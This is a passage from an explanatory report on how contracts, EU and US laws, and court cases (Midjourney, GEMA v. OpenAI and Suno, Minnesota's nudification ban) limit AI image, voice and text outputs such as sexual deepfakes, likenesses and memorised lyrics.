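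Rights holders can abuse the clause too. A studio could choose reference photographs that make the recogniser flag anyone with a similar face, or send hundreds of weak reports to use up the developer's repair time. Both sides should approve the photographs, and the contract can charge the rights holder for reports that the tester finds baseless. Excluding pictures made by the rights holder's agents has little effect if nobody can identify them, so the developer must be able to ask the tester to check the logs for a suspicious account.

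Missing logs could hide breaches, so the contract should presume that a disputed picture came from the service if the fingerprints for the relevant period are missing. That presumption could be unfair after an innocent hardware failure, so the developer should be able to rebut it with other evidence. The parties should also record how they chose the fixed damages, because a court may refuse to enforce an amount that looks like a penalty.

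Finally, a developer may treat capped damages as a fee for continuing to breach the licence. A developer that earns $20 million from a feature could pay the $5 million cap every year and leave the feature unchanged. The rights holder therefore needs the right to end the licence after repeated failures, and to ask a court to stop the feature in the meantime.

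## What laws and courts require of developers

A contract gives no rights to an actor who never signed one, or to a teenager whose face a classmate has put in a sexual picture, so they have to rely on the law. Each legal limit on a model's outputs sets one of three standards, and developers can meet some far more easily than others.

| Standard | What a court or regulator asks | Can a developer comply? |
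|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | Did the model produce the content? | Only by giving up every feature that might produce it |
| Reasonable measures | Were the safeguards good enough? | Yes on a hosted service, but with more difficulty once others hold the weights |
| Removal after notice | Did the company take the content down in time? | Yes for copies on its own service, but not for copies elsewhere |

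A law's name can be misleading. The European Union's new "ban" mostly requires reasonable measures.

### The EU ban on nudification

The EU's ban on AI nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Earlier that year, users of xAI's Grok had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). EU rules for online platforms let the Commission investigate X because Grok was part of it. But those rules don't cover standalone nudification apps, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

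A provision in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The consent rule excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. A realistic picture can break the rule without fully matching the person's real appearance, so a low score from a face-recognition program would not be a complete defence.

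The ban binds providers, which put a system on the EU market and are usually its developers, and deployers, which use a system under their own authority. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a classmate who makes a fake nude at home seems to fall outside the ban, and the police would have to rely on criminal law. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material on purpose, so accidental nudity doesn't count.

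A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make the forbidden material. Even without that intent, it breaks the ban if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A nudification app is therefore illegal because of its purpose, while a general image model is illegal only if its safeguards are missing or too weak.

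Much could depend on the word "reproducible." A forbidden picture is clearly a reproducible outcome if a prompt produces it every time, but an isolated one probably isn't if the service fails only rarely and on no particular prompt.

The regulation's recitals explain its articles and help courts interpret them. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it, which sounds stricter. The recitals mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports, but they don't give a permitted failure rate. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, 0.9 per cent of adversarial attempts across several categories ended in an undetected violation. A regulator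 could accept that as a sufficient reduction, or could object that a determined user can keep trying.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the effects of automated systems, argued while the law was under negotiation that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable for jailbreaks or misuse by other people. The final text partly reflects this position. One successful jailbreak doesn't put a provider in breach, but the provider must prepare for foreseeable ones and correct those it observes or hears about. This resembles a contractual duty to maintain safeguards and repair failures.

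A general image service can probably meet this standard more easily than it can comply with a clause about an actor's likeness, because it can refuse all realistic nudity without identifying the person in the picture. An app that makes nude images with permission has a harder task, because it needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent, which a classifier can't detect from the picture.

The regulation is harder to apply to released weights. Removing a filter that comes with the weights would hardly count as a significant technical modification. Retraining might, but Tae and colleagues needed only minutes to restore nudity in image models from which it had been erased, and the regulation doesn't define how much effort is significant. Its recitals call only for corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, seemingly because nobody can recall published weights.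 They don't excuse the provider from adding safeguards before release.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). The final version could settle some of these points. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

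Enforcement may be weakest against small operators. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so these gaps matter more for a nudification app that runs on somebody else's model than for the largest chatbots.

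### The EU's copyright code

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they meet this requirement. In its copyright chapter, signatories promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users against them in the documentation. These commitments apply whether the developer uses the model in its own product or supplies it to a customer.

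This is another standard that requires reasonable measures but doesn't set a failure rate. A developer with a good lyrics filter could probably meet it even if the filter sometimes missed a song. The measure covers only training content, so it doesn't address a character that a user uploads in a reference picture. It also doesn't protect an actor's face, which is not a copyright work.

The Commission judged the code adequate in August 2025. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

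The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act. Its recitals confirm that developers may still rely on an adequate code, but that signing one creates no presumption of legal compliance. The code also doesn't protect signatories from claims by copyright owners. A court could find that a developer used proportionate safeguards but still infringed a songwriter's copyright.

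### American laws on removal and likeness

The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about.

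A platform can meet this duty with ordinary technology that computes a fingerprint of the reported file and searches for matches. But a newly generated picture of the same person isn't an identical copy, so the victim has to find it and complain again. The duty also falls mainly on services that host users' content. An app with a public feed, like Sora's, would probably be covered, while a generator that sends each picture privately to the person who requested it probably would not. The Act doesn't protect an actor who appears fully clothed in a fake advertisement.

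Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, point out that EU law sets no such deadline, though Britain now has a 48-hour rule too. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found matches for 50 members, 46 of them women. Only eight members had manipulated pictures that were still online. Many of the other matches were old search results or pages linking to nudification tools. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages on websites that had disappeared. A law requiring hosts to remove content doesn't cover those listings, and small offshore hosts can ignore it.

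The NO FAKES bill would protect people's voices and faces outside sexual content. The version introduced in April 2025 would give everyone a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas that are realistic enough to pass for them. Platforms would have to remove replicas after notice, and a company would be liable for a product designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

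State laws differ in whom they bind. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers people who use a voice or likeness without permission and companies that supply tools whose primary purpose or function is to produce one. California restricts the use of digital replicas of dead performers. California and New York also refuse to enforce some vaguely worded contracts that let a company use a replica in place of a performer's work, if the performer had no lawyer or union negotiating for them.

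A developer can easily comply with a rule about a product's primary purpose, because it chooses what it builds and advertises. For the same reason, the rule is weak against a general image or voice model, which may imitate thousands of actors without having been designed to imitate any of them. The EU nudification ban avoids this gap by covering general models with poor safeguards as well as apps built for nudification.

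### The studios' cases against Midjourney

American copyright law is stricter in one respect, because whoever makes an infringing copy is liable even without knowing that it infringes. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in September 2025, three months after Disney and Universal did, and a federal court in California has since consolidated the cases.

The studios argue that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity and could block their characters the same way. Midjourney answers that it can't police tens of millions of users. It says its terms forbid infringement and it relies on notices from rights holders. According to InternetUA, it also argues that training on pictures of protected characters is fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying.

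The evidence mostly supports the studios' claim that filtering is feasible, though a nudity filter is only partial proof because it doesn't have to recognise particular characters. In He and colleagues' tests, prompt rewriting and negative prompts prevented most recognisable pictures once the system had identified the character. ByteDance also improved Seedance markedly, while Midjourney had the worst record for studio characters in VN.ai's October test. An automatic filter is still practical with tens of millions of users, and the cost of building it is spread across them. The stronger objection based on scale is that even a small error rate would block many innocent pictures. No filter could reliably decide which of the remaining ones were parody or fair use.

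Relying on notices is a weaker answer because a notice about one picture of Darth Vader doesn't prevent the next user from generating another. Notices would work much better if Midjourney responded to each one by adding the character shown to a filter.

The legal dispute depends heavily on who makes the picture. If Midjourney does, it may be directly liable. If the user does, the studios have to show that Midjourney is responsible for the user's infringement. That became harder in March 2026, when the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. According to Law360, Midjourney wants to use that decision to narrow the case, while the studios answer that it still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The comparison with internet providers seems strained, because they carry files that other people have made, whereas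 Midjourney's model generates the picture.

Midjourney and the studios also disagree about what evidence the studios must disclose. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) describes how Midjourney tried to remove those limits in July 2026, arguing that training on unlicensed material might turn out to be an industry custom that the studios themselves follow.

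Midjourney asked the studios for every prompt they had tried on its service and every result, not just those that produced allegedly infringing pictures. The full record would help measure how often the service produces such pictures, since a hundred pictures of Batman could come from 110 attempts or from 100,000. The studios don't need that rate to prove that a particular picture infringes, but a judge might want it before deciding what Midjourney must do about the infringement.

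On 29 September the magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models. Midjourney must copy them to cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The parties were therefore still gathering evidence in the autumn, and the main questions were undecided. The studios' lead lawyer has said that the studios want to stop Midjourney from copying their films and programmes, not to close it.

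### Memorised songs in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in reply to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that the lyrics memorised in the model's weights were copies, that the chatbot's replies were further copies, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining covered neither.

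OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the replies because they wrote the prompts. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model, and the simple prompts had not determined the wording of the replies. Under this reasoning, a court could decide differently when someone uses an elaborate adversarial prompt, particularly one that contains much of the song. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

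The same court took a similar view in GEMA's case against Suno in July 2026. It found four kinds of infringement involving six songs: copying them for training, memorising them in the model, offering the model to the public, and reproducing them in outputs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store an imperfect version of a work. The court reasoned that a model contains a copy if the original can be extracted from it.

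If higher courts agree, an output filter will not be enough in Germany, because the memorised copy stays in the weights. A developer who blocked the content without removing it would then infringe copyright merely by keeping the model, and tests that extract a song from a model would become evidence in court.

An English court reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that the weights of Stability's model, Stable Diffusion, were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. The technical findings in the two cases are easier to reconcile than the legal ones, because the two models may have memorised very different amounts. Under the English approach, a developer that blocks the outputs faces much less legal risk from what remains in the weights.

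The Munich court also barred Suno from producing outputs that closely imitate the six songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. A German court can fine a company up to €250,000 for each breach of such an order, but only if the company was at fault. A developer that had done everything it reasonably could would have a defence against the fine, though the order would remain in force. The order also covers few enough songs that Suno could test its model for imitations of each one.

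### Whether an absolute ban can work

Critics argue that absolute bans demand the impossible and so punish careful and careless companies alike. Supporters of strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took care, answer that a law can change behaviour without perfect compliance. A company that can't make a feature safe enough can withdraw it or limit who uses it.

Minnesota has come close to testing this. Its law bans AI nudification, which it defines as adding a realistic "intimate part" that was not in the original image. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Suppose each picture counts as a violation, careful safeguards are no defence, and a photo editor fails once in ten million edits. The expected penalty is

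$500,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 5 cents per edit,

which could easily exceed the profit. To bring it down to one cent, the failure rate would have to be one in 50 million, and it would take about 150 million clean tests to support that claim. A company would find it much cheaper to stop users from changing the clothes on photographs of people. X did something similar in January 2026, when it blocked Grok from undressing real people, though public outrage and threats from regulators were the cause.

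The law took effect on 1 August 2026, and xAI sued to stop it. The company says the law restricts constitutionally protected speech, while Minnesota says it is narrowly tailored to non-consensual sexual images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). In September a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed before suing. On 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Neither decision settles whether the ban is constitutional.

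Strict liability works best when a developer can prevent the forbidden content by removing a feature that few customers need. Most image services lose little by refusing realistic nudes. To obey a rule against one actor's face, however, the developer must either recognise her or stop drawing realistic people altogether. A large penalty per picture would also encourage the same overblocking as strict contract terms. People would then be refused innocent pictures and have no claim against the developer.

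The size of the penalty matters as much as the strictness of the rule. In an American copyright case, a studio can claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work without proving its losses or the infringer's profits. The maximum for 150 works is $22.5 million, while the studios' complaint put Midjourney's 2024 revenue at $300 million. More infringing pictures of the same works don't raise the maximum, so the studios need a court order if they want Midjourney to change its service.

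Strict liability also has little effect on operators that regulators can't find. Shultz and colleagues say that most of the harm from sexual deepfakes occurs on small, often offshore sites, and want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have duties too. A payment company can cut off a nudification app without knowing anything about its model. Even a very large fine comes too late for weights that are already public, because the developer can no longer withdraw them. The threat of a fine could still deter it from publishing the next model.
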